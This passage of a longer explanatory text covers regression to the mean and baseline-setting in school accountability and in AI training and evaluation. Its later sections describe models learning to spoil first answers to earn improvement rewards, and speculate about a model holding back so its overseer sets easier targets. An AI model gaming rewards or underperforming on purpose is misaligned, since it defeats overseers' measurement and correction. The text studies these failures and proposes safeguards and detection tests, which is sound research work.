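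Chay and colleagues used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. In the example, schools that scored 39 should rebound by 4.4 points and schools that scored 41 by 3.6. These rebounds are nearly equal, and fitting a line to the gains on each side of the cutoff removes the small difference. A sudden jump in gains at the cutoff is then evidence that the program worked. Chay and colleagues found that P-900 did raise scores, but by much less than people had believed. The design estimates the effect only for schools near the cutoff, and the other schools add little information.

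### Retesting the prompts a model failed

Developers often collect the prompts a model got wrong, change something, and rerun them. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 prompts of three kinds, and the developer then applies a fix that has no effect.

| Prompts | Chance of success on each attempt | Failures on first run | Failures that succeed on second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| 300 | 50% | 150 | 75 |
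| 200 | 10% | 180 | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 62% on average | 380 | 138 |

The fix seems to repair 138 of the 380 failures, or 36%. If the developer also reran the 620 prompts that had succeeded, 138 of them would now fail, so the success rate would be 62% both times. The regression formula also gives 36%. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean is 0.62 and the reliability of a single attempt is about 0.414, so the expected retest score of a failed prompt is 0.62 + 0.414 × (0 − 0.62) = 0.36.

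In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict what short programs print. The model wrote its own practice programs, and an interpreter ran them to supply the right answers. Schröder trained it in three rounds and repeated the whole procedure four times. The exam consisted of 889 programs that the starting model had failed on all four attempts. Schröder later drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without regard to what the model could do.

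| Model | Correct on exam of past failures (average, out of 889) | Correct on fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | about 116 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | about 169 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 219 | 16.7% |

The first round looks like the most successful of the three on the exam of past failures, but it produced no measurable gain on the fresh exam, where the later rounds brought real gains. Schröder attributes most of the first round's apparent gain to how he selected the questions. The cause is visible in the fresh exam, where accuracy after round 1 fell by 37 percentage points on the programs the starting model had answered correctly and rose by 4 points on those it had missed. The model had missed eleven times as many programs as it had answered correctly, so the two changes almost canceled out.

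The luck in this case came from training rather than random sampling. When Schröder retrained models on identical data with a different random seed, average accuracy stayed about the same, but the models differed in which programs they got right. The starting model gave the same results on every run of the exam, so rerunning it on its failures would have shown no rebound. A developer in this position needs new questions, or a comparison model that has gone through similar training without the ingredient being tested.

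Averaging many attempts doesn't always remove regression to the mean either. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two versions of a Llama model by having each answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Among the 454 questions on which the old version had scored 20% or less, the new one did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Among the 187 on which the old version had scored at least 80%, the new one did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Ten attempts per question removed most of the sampling noise, but the two versions still differed somewhat in which questions they were good at, which is enough to keep the correlation between their scores below 1. Part of the pattern also arises because a score near zero has little room to fall. Cacioli left out questions that both versions always got right or always got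 wrong, which makes the changes look larger. Regression doesn't explain everything, because the new version did worse in physics but better in law, economics and psychology.

The rebound can also be small. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) told small language models that their previous answer was wrong and asked them to answer again, and accuracy rose by only 2.45% on average. A model that fails the same prompts every time has a reliability close to 1, so bad luck explains few of its failures. Scoring every question is fairer than scoring only the failures, because revising a wrong answer can't lower accuracy. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 revise all its answers to a set of reasoning questions, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

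### Which learning signals are exposed

Regression to the mean does not bias rewards when the baseline equals the learner's true expected performance. Suppose a model solves a task half the time and is not improving. If the overseer subtracts 0.5, the next attempt scores zero on average, regardless of earlier results. If the overseer subtracts the result of the last attempt instead, the next one averages +0.5 after a failure and −0.5 after a success. The group average in GRPO also avoids this bias because the model makes all the attempts in a group at the same stage of its training. This holds only if the overseer doesn't pick groups for their high or low scores.

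Subtracting a single earlier result does limited harm if the algorithm uses the difference only to compute an update. That result is the same number for every action the learner might take now, so, as proved earlier, subtracting it adds noise without changing the average direction of learning. The greater harm comes when someone treats the difference as evidence of improvement, for instance to decide which method to keep or which learner deserves a prize.

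The best result so far is a particularly bad baseline. Suppose a developer tests ten saved versions of a model on 100 questions each, and all ten have a true success rate of 60%. The best of them will score about 67.5% on average. If that score becomes the standard for the next version, an equally good model will on average appear about 7.5 points worse, and a model that has improved by 5 points will still appear about 2.5 points worse.

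Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a similar error in research on coding agents. Developers can give these agents "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of task. Skills help on average but seem to hurt on some tasks, so a natural rule is to load a skill only if the agent does badly without it. Zhang and Long tested a version of this rule that loaded the skill when the agent scored below 80% without it. They used public records in which each agent had attempted each task up to three times with its skill and up to three times without.

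| How Zhang and Long scored the rule | Gain over always loading the skill |
|---|---|
| On the same attempts that the rule used to decide | +2.9 points |
| The same, after shuffling the "with skill" and "without skill" labels | +4.5 points |
| On attempts set aside beforehand | +0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +0.9) |

Shuffling the labels removes any real effect of the skills, so the 4.5 points in the second row must come from the scoring method. Zhang and Long illustrate this with an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with or without the skill. Without the skill, it passes all three attempts 34% of the time. In those cases, the rule leaves the skill out and receives a score of 100%, although the agent's real success rate is 70%. This adds about 10 points to the average score for the task without any change in the agent's ability.

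The records also show that luck explains most of the apparent loss, but not all of it. Zhang and Long selected the cases in which the skill seemed to hurt, where scores had fallen by 56 points on average. On the attempts they had set aside, scores for the same cases still fell by 10 points.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to measure the baseline again after choosing whom to help. Learners selected for scoring 30 will average 38 on a second test, and the overseer can measure their progress from there. Selecting again based on the second result would bring back the regression effect. In the example with 1,000 prompts, 242 fail twice, and if a developer keeps only those, 24% of them will succeed on the third run without any fix.

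An untreated comparison group shows how large the rebound would have been anyway. With a model, each prompt can serve as its own comparison, because the developer can rerun both the old and new versions on it. If the new version passes 190 of the 380 failed prompts and the old one passes 138 on its second try, the fix caused about 52 of the successes. The developer should also run both versions on the 620 prompts that had succeeded, to check whether the fix made any of them fail. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) includes a similar check. Rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 test items changed one result, while an edited prompt in another run changed ten, six for the better and four for the worse. The edit therefore probably caused most of those ten changes, even though the net gain was only two items.

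When researchers can't rerun everything, their choice of what to rerun matters. Cohen (1995), in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, advises those who can repeat only 10 of 100 problems to rank them by their first scores and take every tenth one, so that the sample includes lucky and unlucky results in roughly the right proportions.

If a second measurement is impossible, the overseer can use shrinkage, replacing the earlier score with the estimate from the regression formula. A learner who scored 30 and later scores 45 has a raw gain of 15, but a gain of only 7 from the shrunken baseline of 38. Shrinkage has the largest effect where the test is least reliable, so it also keeps skills with very short tests from dominating a list of the most improved. The estimate depends on choosing the right mean. If the learner who scored 30 comes from a class that averages 35, and the reliability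 within that class is also 0.6, the shrunken baseline is 32 and the gain is 13.

Conditional growth compares learners with others who had similar earlier scores. This cancels the rebound in much the same way, because the comparison group rebounds too. But it also leaves open which group's average a learner should be expected to return to.

### Lord's paradox

In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord described two statisticians who study how a university's diet affects men and women. They have each student's weight in September and June. Individuals have gained or lost weight, but within each sex the distribution of weights is the same in both months. One statistician compares average gains, finds that both are zero, and sees no sign that the diet affected either sex. The other compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds that the men were heavier in June, and concludes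 that the diet affected the sexes differently.

Suppose men average 80 kg and women 60 kg in both September and June, and the correlation between the two weighings is 0.6 within each sex. Among students who weigh 70 kg in September, the men are 10 kg below the male average and weigh 80 − 0.6 × 10 = 74 kg on average in June, while the women are 10 kg above the female average and weigh 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 66 kg. The adjusted comparison therefore shows a difference of 8 kg, although neither group's average has changed.

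The same thing happens to growth scores when we compare two schools, whose pupils average 80 and 60 points, instead of the sexes. If neither average changes over the year, the schools have equal average raw gains. But the school averaging 80 does better on conditional growth, because its pupils regress toward a higher average than pupils at the other school with the same starting score. An overseer who switches from raw gains to conditional growth to deal with regression may therefore reward schools for enrolling stronger pupils.

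In 1983 the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued that both of Lord's statisticians describe the data correctly. They disagree about what the diet caused, which depends on what would have happened without it, and the data can't show that. Raw gain gives the right answer if, without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. The adjusted comparison gives the right answer if, without the treatment, learners with the same starting score would have reached the same later score on average, whichever group they were in. The second assumption is reasonable when the starting score alone decides who gets the treatment, as with a strict cutoff. It is doubtful when the groups already differed in ways the starting score doesn't capture.

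AI developers can often avoid choosing between raw gain and the adjusted comparison by training copies of one saved model with two different methods. Both copies start at the same level, so the two measures give the same result. If the models started at different levels, developers have to defend the assumption behind one measure or the other.

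## Keeping the learner from lowering its own baseline

Regression to the mean creates false gains when a baseline is low by chance. A baseline can also be low because whoever benefits from a large gain helped set it. Many English primary schools were in this position for years, and some AI models have learned to lower their own baselines during training.

### Age-7 assessments in English schools

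The English government has long judged primary schools partly by the progress their pupils make between ages 7 and 11. The results at 11 come mainly from national tests, but from 2003 the results at 7 came from the pupils' own teachers. The Department for Education's *Primary school accountability in 2025* (2025) explains the calculation with a pupil called Jamie. When Jamie is 7, the teacher's judgments are worth 8 points in reading, 6 in writing and 10 in mathematics. The reading and writing points average 7, and averaging that with the mathematics points gives 8.5. Pupils with similar points average 107.85 on the mathematics test at 11. Jamie scores 108, for a progress score of 0.15.

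Suppose the teacher had been unsure about Jamie's mathematics and given 8 points instead of 10, lowering Jamie's average at age 7 to 7.5. If pupils with 7.5 points average 105 at age 11, the same test result of 108 would give Jamie a progress score of 3. The school's score is the average of its pupils' scores, so grading many pupils a little cautiously at age 7 could raise it considerably.

Only primary schools that taught children from 5 to 11 had this incentive, because they set their own baseline and were later judged against it. Some children instead attend an infant school until they are 7 and then move to a separate junior school. The age-7 results were the infant school's final results, so it had a reason to mark generously, and the junior school had to accept those results as its baseline.

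FFT Education Datalab investigated a complaint from junior schools that infant schools inflated pupils' marks at age 7. Pupils did seem to make poor progress in junior schools and remarkably good progress in infant schools. But from age 5 to age 11, pairs of infant and junior schools did about as well as primary schools. The age-7 score cancels out over the whole period, so raising or lowering it only moves credit from one stage to the other.

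Until 2003, outside examiners marked the age-7 tests, and infant schools' results were only slightly higher than primary schools'. After teachers took over the marking, the gap grew much wider. FFT Education Datalab concluded from this that primary schools had lowered their marks, rather than that infant schools had raised theirs. It also found that when infant schools became part of primary schools, their apparent effectiveness faded. This finding fits either explanation, because a school that merges loses its reason to mark high and gains a reason to mark low.

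Tes' *Infant school KS1 assessments more generous than primaries'* reports on a later analysis, in which FFT Education Datalab compared teachers' judgments with test scores using the 2018 results of 100,000 pupils in 2,400 schools. Among pupils with the same test score, those in infant schools tended to get better teacher assessments. Infant schools were also more likely to rate pupils as meeting the expected standard when their test scores fell short of it. This suggests that some of the gap may come from generosity in infant schools, though the analysis does not offer a cause.

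There are more innocent explanations for the low marks. The gap was widest for high-attaining pupils, whom teachers could place at Level 3. FFT Education Datalab notes that all Level 3 pupils counted as equal, so a school that gave a borderline child Level 3 would later have to show progress from the same starting point as for a much stronger child. Primary teachers also worked with older children, and may have set a higher standard for Level 3 as a result. Dylan Wiliam, a professor of educational assessment, commented on the analysis that a level was supposed to mean the same at any age, although the curriculum behind it differed by age. FFT Education Datalab does not accuse the schools of cheating. Judging young children's work involves many close calls, and teachers can lower a baseline by choosing the lower level in most of them.

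As with Progress 8, the pandemic left two year groups without a baseline, the pupils who finished primary school in 2024 and 2025. The Department for Education considered three other assessments as substitutes and rejected them all on statistical grounds. The age-7 results can serve as the baseline again for pupils who finish in 2026 and 2027. From 2028, the baseline will be the Reception Baseline Assessment, which pupils take in their first year of school. A primary school can't lower that baseline by teaching badly beforehand, because it has barely begun to teach the children. But moving the baseline earlier does not by itself remove the other problem, that a school may prefer its new pupils to score low.

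### The ratchet effect

Cautious marking changes only the record of what pupils know, but if teachers hold back effort to avoid a harder target next year, the pupils learn less. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Macartney (2014), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, starts from a model that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1980. A worker produces y this year, and the employer pays for output above a target based on last year's output:

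pay this year = b × (y this year − α × y last year)

An extra unit of output earns the worker b now but costs them αb next year, because it raises the target. If the worker values next year's money at δ times this year's, the extra unit is worth b(1 − δα). With α = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, that is 28% of what it would be worth under a fixed target. The ratchet effect is hard to detect in this model because all workers hold back by the same amount every year, so there is nobody to compare them with.

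Macartney compared schools in North Carolina. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid bonuses to all the teachers and the principal of a school if its pupils met growth targets based on those pupils' earlier scores. Some schools ended at fifth grade, while others kept their pupils through sixth or eighth grade. When fifth graders do very well, their next target rises, and the staff who taught them have to meet it only if the school continues past fifth grade. If the ratchet effect is real, fifth-grade results should therefore be better in schools that end at fifth grade.

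Simply comparing scores would be misleading because the schools differed in other ways. For example, those with more grades were more often rural. Macartney therefore compared how much fifth-grade scores had changed in each type of school since before the bonuses began, then subtracted the same difference for earlier grades such as fourth. This removes permanent differences between the schools and any trend that affected all grades in one type of school. The result would still be misleading if something else had changed fifth grade in only one type.

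Fifth-grade scores were higher in schools that ended at fifth grade, by 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation compared with schools that went to eighth grade, and by 3.9% to 5.6% compared with schools that went to sixth. These differences are more than a third of the effect of pay for percentile in the Chinese trial. They may understate the ratchet effect, because schools with more grades also have more future targets to protect in fourth grade, and the method subtracts that difference. The theory predicts a larger gap with schools that went to eighth grade than with schools that went to sixth, but the two ranges overlap, and only 36 schools ended at sixth grade throughout the period.

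Principals could also have produced this pattern by moving their best teachers to different grades. Macartney estimates that differences in effort account for more than half of the effect and reassigning teachers for a smaller part. Macartney infers effort from scores, because nobody observed how hard the teachers worked.

The ratchet effect depends on how much the target rises compared with how much pupils retain. Suppose an extra point this year raises next year's target by 0.9 points and next year's score by 0.7. The school then loses 0.2 points against its next target. If both rise by 0.7, good teaching carries no later penalty. Macartney suggests lowering targets this way, but notes that an easier target may also weaken the incentive to work hard now.

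### When a model spoils its first answer

A model that revises its own work can lower its baseline within a single attempt. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find parts of objects in pictures, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box around the part, criticizes its answer and gives a final box. The main measure of quality is overlap with the correct box, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The reward had several components, one of which was for improvement from the first box to the final one.

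In one training run, the improvement component was max(0, final − first). The overlap of the first box rose for a while and then collapsed toward zero, because the model had learned to draw bad first boxes that left more room for improvement. Mehrab and colleagues prevented the collapse by comparing the final box with whichever was better, the model's own first box or the box from SAM3, a separate image model. They had computed SAM3's results before training, so the learner could not change them.

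The table below shows why this helps. It assumes that the final overlap is always 0.8 and the outside model's is 0.6. The last two columns add a separate reward equal to the first overlap, because Mehrab and colleagues' full design also rewarded the first box for its quality.

| First overlap | Final minus first | Final minus the better of first and 0.6 | Final minus first, plus reward for first | Final minus the better of first and 0.6, plus reward for first |
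|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Rewarding only the difference gives the model the most reward for the worst first box. With the outside baseline, the model gains nothing by lowering the first box below 0.6, though it still gains a little by lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6. If the first box is also rewarded but there is no outside baseline, its quality doesn't change the total reward, because a worse first box loses exactly as much reward as it adds through the difference. With both safeguards, a first box below 0.6 reduces the model's reward.

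The cause of the collapse in the actual run is less clear. Mehrab and colleagues present the run as a test of both safeguards, but the only change they specify is removing the outside baseline. If the reward for the first box was still in place, the model had no direct incentive to spoil that box, which may have drifted because nothing in the reward kept it good. If that reward was also missing, the model had a strong incentive to draw bad first boxes. Either way, the run shows that a model can lose its first-attempt ability while training for improvement.

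In the full design, the model often revised its answers early in training, and the revisions helped. Later, its first answers became almost as good as the final ones, and the model mostly stopped revising them. When Mehrab and colleagues asked the trained model for one answer without revision, it scored 75.40 on their main test, compared with 75.56 for the full procedure. A shrinking improvement reward can therefore be a sign that training has worked.

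### Checks for a spoiled first answer

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to handle disagreement. A model answers a question, writes an argument against its own answer, judges whether the argument's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. The reward gives extra credit for a correct final answer when both the first answer and the argument were wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng note that a model could exploit this by answering badly at first, and that this "has been observed in this codebase". Their appendix on the exploit gives no measurements of that incident, but it describes how they checked the models they report on.

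Their reward already removes most of the incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose. A right first answer earns 1 point and a right final answer earns another, for a total of 2. If the first answer and the argument are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 points, so the total is the same. (Judging the argument correctly earns another 0.4 in both cases.) A deliberate mistake would gain nothing even if the model could always recover from it, and in practice it rarely does. On the main set of test questions, the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time when neither earlier answer was right.

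The first check was whether first answers got worse. Average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. A rise alone doesn't rule out the exploit, because the models might have improved even more without the extra credit. Training for first-answer accuracy alone is a better comparison. It produced 54.1% and 37.0%, so the exploit had no visible effect on first-answer accuracy.

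Abbasloo and Cheng also checked whether the models copied the answer in the opposing argument. When training rewarded only the first answer, the final answer matched the argument's answer 69% of the time. When training also rewarded correct judgments of the argument, they matched 39% to 42% of the time. A third check showed that the models were not gaining reward through badly formatted answers.

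A model that stubbornly refuses good corrections would pass all three checks, as Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge. They penalize stubbornness in the reward and measure it separately. Training raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy after a challenge but made it worse at accepting valid corrections. It kept a right answer against a wrong argument 89% of the time, up from 53%. But when its first answer was wrong and the argument was right, it ended on the right answer 53% of the time, down from 84%.

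### The algebra of SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, the best-known method that rewards a model for improving its own answer. The Google DeepMind team at first had the opposite problem from a lowered baseline. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts, the model gave its best answer on the first attempt and then hardly changed it. They added a bonus for improvement to encourage revision.

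Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two attempts, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is a(r₂ − r₁), and adding everything together gives

r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − a)r₁ + (1 + a)r₂

Kumar and colleagues set *a* to 10, which gives the first answer a weight of −9 and the second a weight of 11. Even with the bonus for change, the total is just a weighted sum of the two answers' status scores.

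What the model learns depends on how the algorithm divides this total between the attempts.

| First answer | Second answer | Total | Credit to first attempt in SCoRe | Credit to second attempt in SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 | 1 | −10 |

Suppose the algorithm credits the total to both attempts. A model that can answer correctly both times gets 2 points for doing so and 11 for answering correctly only the second time. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong would earn more points on average even if the model then got the second one right only one time in five, since 11 × 0.2 is 2.2.

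SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt separately. The first attempt gets only r₁, so a right first answer always earns more than a wrong one. The second gets r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁). The first answer is fixed by then, so a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whether the first was right or wrong. By the earlier proof about baselines, subtracting 10r₁ does not change the average direction of learning, so on average the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11.

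Partial separation can leave the incentive to lower the baseline in place. If the first attempt also gets credit for the second attempt's reward, discounted by a factor γ, the total weight on r₁ is 1 − γa, which is negative when a is larger than 1/γ. With γ = 0.8 and a = 10, for example, the weight is −7. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with a = 1, which gives a weight of 0.2. The model did not learn to correct itself, and again gave its best answer first and barely revised it.

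SCoRe also limits changes to the first attempt. In an initial stage of training, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a KL penalty discourages the model's first answers from moving away from those of the original model. The penalty grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. Without it, training on second attempts could change first attempts too, since one network produces both. A strong penalty also prevents first answers from improving, so Kumar and colleagues relax it in the second stage, when both attempts earn rewards.

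A 2024 experiment tested the bonus on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second with the bonus, and from 60.0% to 62.6% without it. That nine-problem difference on the second attempt is weak evidence that the bonus helped. The experiment also can't show whether subtracting the first attempt's score mattered, because the bonus also gave the second attempt more weight. But the equal first-attempt scores suggest that the bonus did not cause the model to spoil its first answers.

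Abbasloo and Cheng later ran SCoRe on the two models in their study, again crediting each attempt separately. First answers improved on average with both models, although Gemma-2 9B reached only 32.9%, compared with 37.0% after training for first-answer accuracy alone. The anchor may have slowed Gemma's improvement, and so may the initial stage, which took up half the training and didn't reward first answers.

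### Small models and CoCoS

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried SCoRe's anchor on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The anchor penalty rose sharply, the reward fell to zero and training collapsed. They suspected that the model repeated itself so much that a penalty for changing its first program would also limit changes to its second. Of its wrong second programs, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. To test this explanation, they first taught the model to give different answers on its two attempts, and training with the anchor then no longer collapsed.

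Their own method, CoCoS, drops the anchor and uses the reward

(r₂ − r₁) + 0.5r₁ = r₂ − 0.5r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass, and the algorithm credits the total to both attempts. When Cho and colleagues left out the 0.5r₁ term, training often increased r₂ − r₁ by making the first program worse. Including the term reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because the total still subtracts half of r₁. A model that writes a perfect program twice earns 0.5, while one that fails every test and then repairs the program earns 1.

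In the main experiment, first attempts nevertheless reached 45.0% accuracy and second attempts 54.2%. First attempts were at 9.0% when reinforcement learning began, but much of the rise may be recovery from an earlier stage of training, before which the model scored 43.8% with three examples in the prompt. First attempts may have stayed good because the model still tended to repeat itself. If the second program is a copy of the first, the reward is half that program's quality, so a better first program gets a higher reward. This protection weakens as the model gets better at repairs. Once it can repair a spoiled program more than half the time, spoiling the first program brings a higher average reward than writing a perfect program twice.

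### Learning an exploit without planning it

A model can learn to give worse first answers without understanding the reward. Suppose it makes four attempts at a picture, all with a final overlap of 0.8, and its first boxes overlap by 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The improvements are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2. Group-relative training therefore makes the attempt with the worst first box more likely, and the two with the best first boxes less likely. Over many updates, this lowers the quality of first boxes. Trial and error is thus enough to explain the poor first boxes that Mehrab and colleagues call deliberate.

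To hold back deliberately, a learner must expect good results to raise a later target. Macartney's study is the best evidence of this here, because the schools differed in how long they would face higher targets. Some principals may have learned from experience that a very good year makes the next bonus harder to win, but they would still have been acting on an expectation about the future. Commenting on the English results, the former headteacher Jill Berry said it was understandable that teachers were cautious about high marks that would raise their colleagues' targets.

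The experiments on models do not provide comparable evidence. They all study how training credits the first of two answers within a single attempt. None tests whether a model would do worse now to get an easier target in a later round of training. Ordinary updates do not reward this strategy, as explained earlier, but a model that knows how its overseer sets targets could in principle work it out.

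An overseer could adapt Macartney's design to test whether a model takes future targets into account. It would give the model the same task several times and tell it that the score will set the target for no later rounds, one later round or five. If the score drops as soon as the number of later rounds increases, with no further training, the model is probably taking those targets into account. An exploit that the model learned by trial and error should instead appear gradually during training. The test can't fully separate the two, because training could also teach a model to react to such announcements.

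### Safeguards and warning signs

The most direct safeguard is a baseline that the learner can't influence, such as the score of a frozen model. In England, the gap between infant and primary schools was small as long as outside examiners marked the age-7 tests. If an outside baseline is too high for the learner to beat, the learner has no incentive to improve, and a warning sign is an improvement reward that is almost always zero. A baseline that is too low leaves room for the exploit. When SAM3 found nothing in a picture, for example, Mehrab and colleagues' baseline was zero, and only the learner's own first box remained as a comparison. The warning sign in this case is that first answers are worse on the tasks where the outside baseline is lowest.

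Rewarding the first attempt also helps if the reward is large enough. When the algorithm credits the total reward to both attempts, the weight on the first answer's quality is the reward for a right first answer minus the improvement bonus. With a bonus of 10, that reward would have to exceed 10 to keep the weight positive. Crediting each attempt separately avoids the problem. But if the first attempt counts for too much, the model may stop revising, as happened before Kumar and colleagues added their bonus. A warning sign is that the second answer nearly always repeats the first, even when the first was wrong.

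Anchoring can protect first answers while the model learns to revise. An anchor penalty that keeps rising while the reward falls is a sign of the collapse that Cho and colleagues saw. If first-attempt accuracy stays flat long after revision has improved, the anchor may be keeping first attempts from improving.

Under any design, the overseer should plot the quality of first and final attempts separately throughout training, because a plot of the difference alone can hide a decline. When Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe on programming problems, the gain from revision was 9.2 percentage points larger than the original model's, but 1.3 of those points came from a lower first-attempt score. The drop was only two problems out of 164, so it may have been chance, but a larger drop would have made the method look even better on this measure.

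The plot should cover the whole run because first answers in Mehrab and colleagues' experiment improved before they collapsed. The overseer should also sometimes ask for a single answer without mentioning a second attempt. If the model does clearly better on those questions than on its first attempts elsewhere, it may have learned to hold back when it expects a chance to revise.

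## Fitting human praise and criticism to the learning algorithm

A frozen model gives an overseer a fixed baseline. A person who praises and criticizes a learner also has a baseline, which is what they have come to expect of it, but nobody records that baseline and it shifts as the learner improves. Whether this causes problems depends on how the learning algorithm interprets the person's numerical feedback.

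### The same step, praised or criticized

Researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as training goes on, but the trainers might have been getting tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for stronger evidence that expectations matter. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock to treats, with 0 for doing nothing.

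The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. In the first two rounds, the participant's group determined whether the dog went straight through the green squares, took a detour around them or took the shortest permitted route. In the third round the dog took the detour for every group, so all the participants scored the same first step.

| Dog's route in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step | Median |
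|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| The detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog cross the green squares praised the step, while those who had seen it take the detour or the shortest route criticized it. Feedback from these last two groups did not differ significantly. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part.

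The participants' scores reflected more than change in the dog's behavior. A dog that took the detour for the third time had not got worse, but its mean score was −18.3 rather than zero. The participants may have expected two rounds of feedback to have had some effect, or judged quality as well as improvement.

### Why advantage resembles good training

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three strategies for giving feedback, based on research into training by reward. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it, and can eventually stop. With differential feedback, the trainer gives more praise for larger improvements. With policy shaping, the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then criticizes it once the learner can do better.

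Feedback equal to the advantage does all of this. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9 points. At first the learner picks the worst action 90% of the time, and later it picks the best action 90% of the time. In both cases, it picks each of the other two actions 5% of the time.

| Action | Value | Advantage while the learner mostly does the worst | Advantage once it mostly does the best |
|---|---|---|---|
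| Worst | 2 | −0.5 | −6.45 |
| Middle | 5 | +2.5 | −3.45 |
| Best | 9 | +6.5 | +0.55 |

As the learner's average rises from 2.5 to 8.45, praise for the best action almost disappears. The middle action receives praise until the average passes 5, and criticism afterwards. But the best action always scores 4 points more than the middle one, so the difference between their feedback stays the same.

### Three ways to read a person's number

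An algorithm can treat a trainer's numerical feedback as a reward and look for the behavior that will earn the most reward over time. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, instead treats the feedback as a stable rating. It learns to predict the rating the trainer would give each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences.

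COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues propose, treats the number as an advantage. If the learner takes action a in situation s and receives feedback f, COACH changes the learner's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α f ∇log π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the step. This is the standard update from the proof about baselines, with f in place of the reward minus the baseline. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

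The same proof shows that a trainer's outdated expectations won't misdirect the learner, as long as the trainer applies the same expectation to every action in a situation. A trainer who still expects 2.5 points from a learner that now averages 8.45 will give the middle action +2.5 and the best one +6.5, so the best action will still be 4 points ahead.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People can't react that quickly, so the algorithm credited feedback to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, in shrinking amounts, to the actions before it. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, the credit halved with about every half second further back in time. For a special reward of +4, it halved only after nearly four minutes, so the trainer could reinforce a long sequence of actions.

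The robot learned five behaviors, each in under two minutes. In one, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and gave feedback of +4 when the robot arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviors but neither of the two that combined several skills.

TAMER also forgot learned behavior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a burst of praise for staying still adds up to 10, and moving forward has a rating of 4. Later the robot stays still and gets a single +1. TAMER then adjusts the rating for staying still toward 1. Once that rating falls below 4, the robot moves forward, even though the trainer has only ever praised it for staying still. With COACH, by contrast, a +1 always makes the action more likely.

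The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how each algorithm would respond. The demonstration shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but not that it suits untrained users.

### What the E-COACH proofs cover

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) start from the problem that nobody knows in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Their variant, E-COACH, credits each piece of feedback to every action so far in the attempt and multiplies it by the discount factor γ for each step that has passed. They prove that E-COACH converges under three kinds of feedback.

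With reward feedback, the trainer scores only the immediate worth of each step. An action's credit is then the sum of its own score and all later scores, which is what standard reinforcement learning maximizes. With advantage feedback, later scores average zero, as shown earlier, so an action's credit is on average just its own advantage. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action is the one they had in mind and 0 otherwise.

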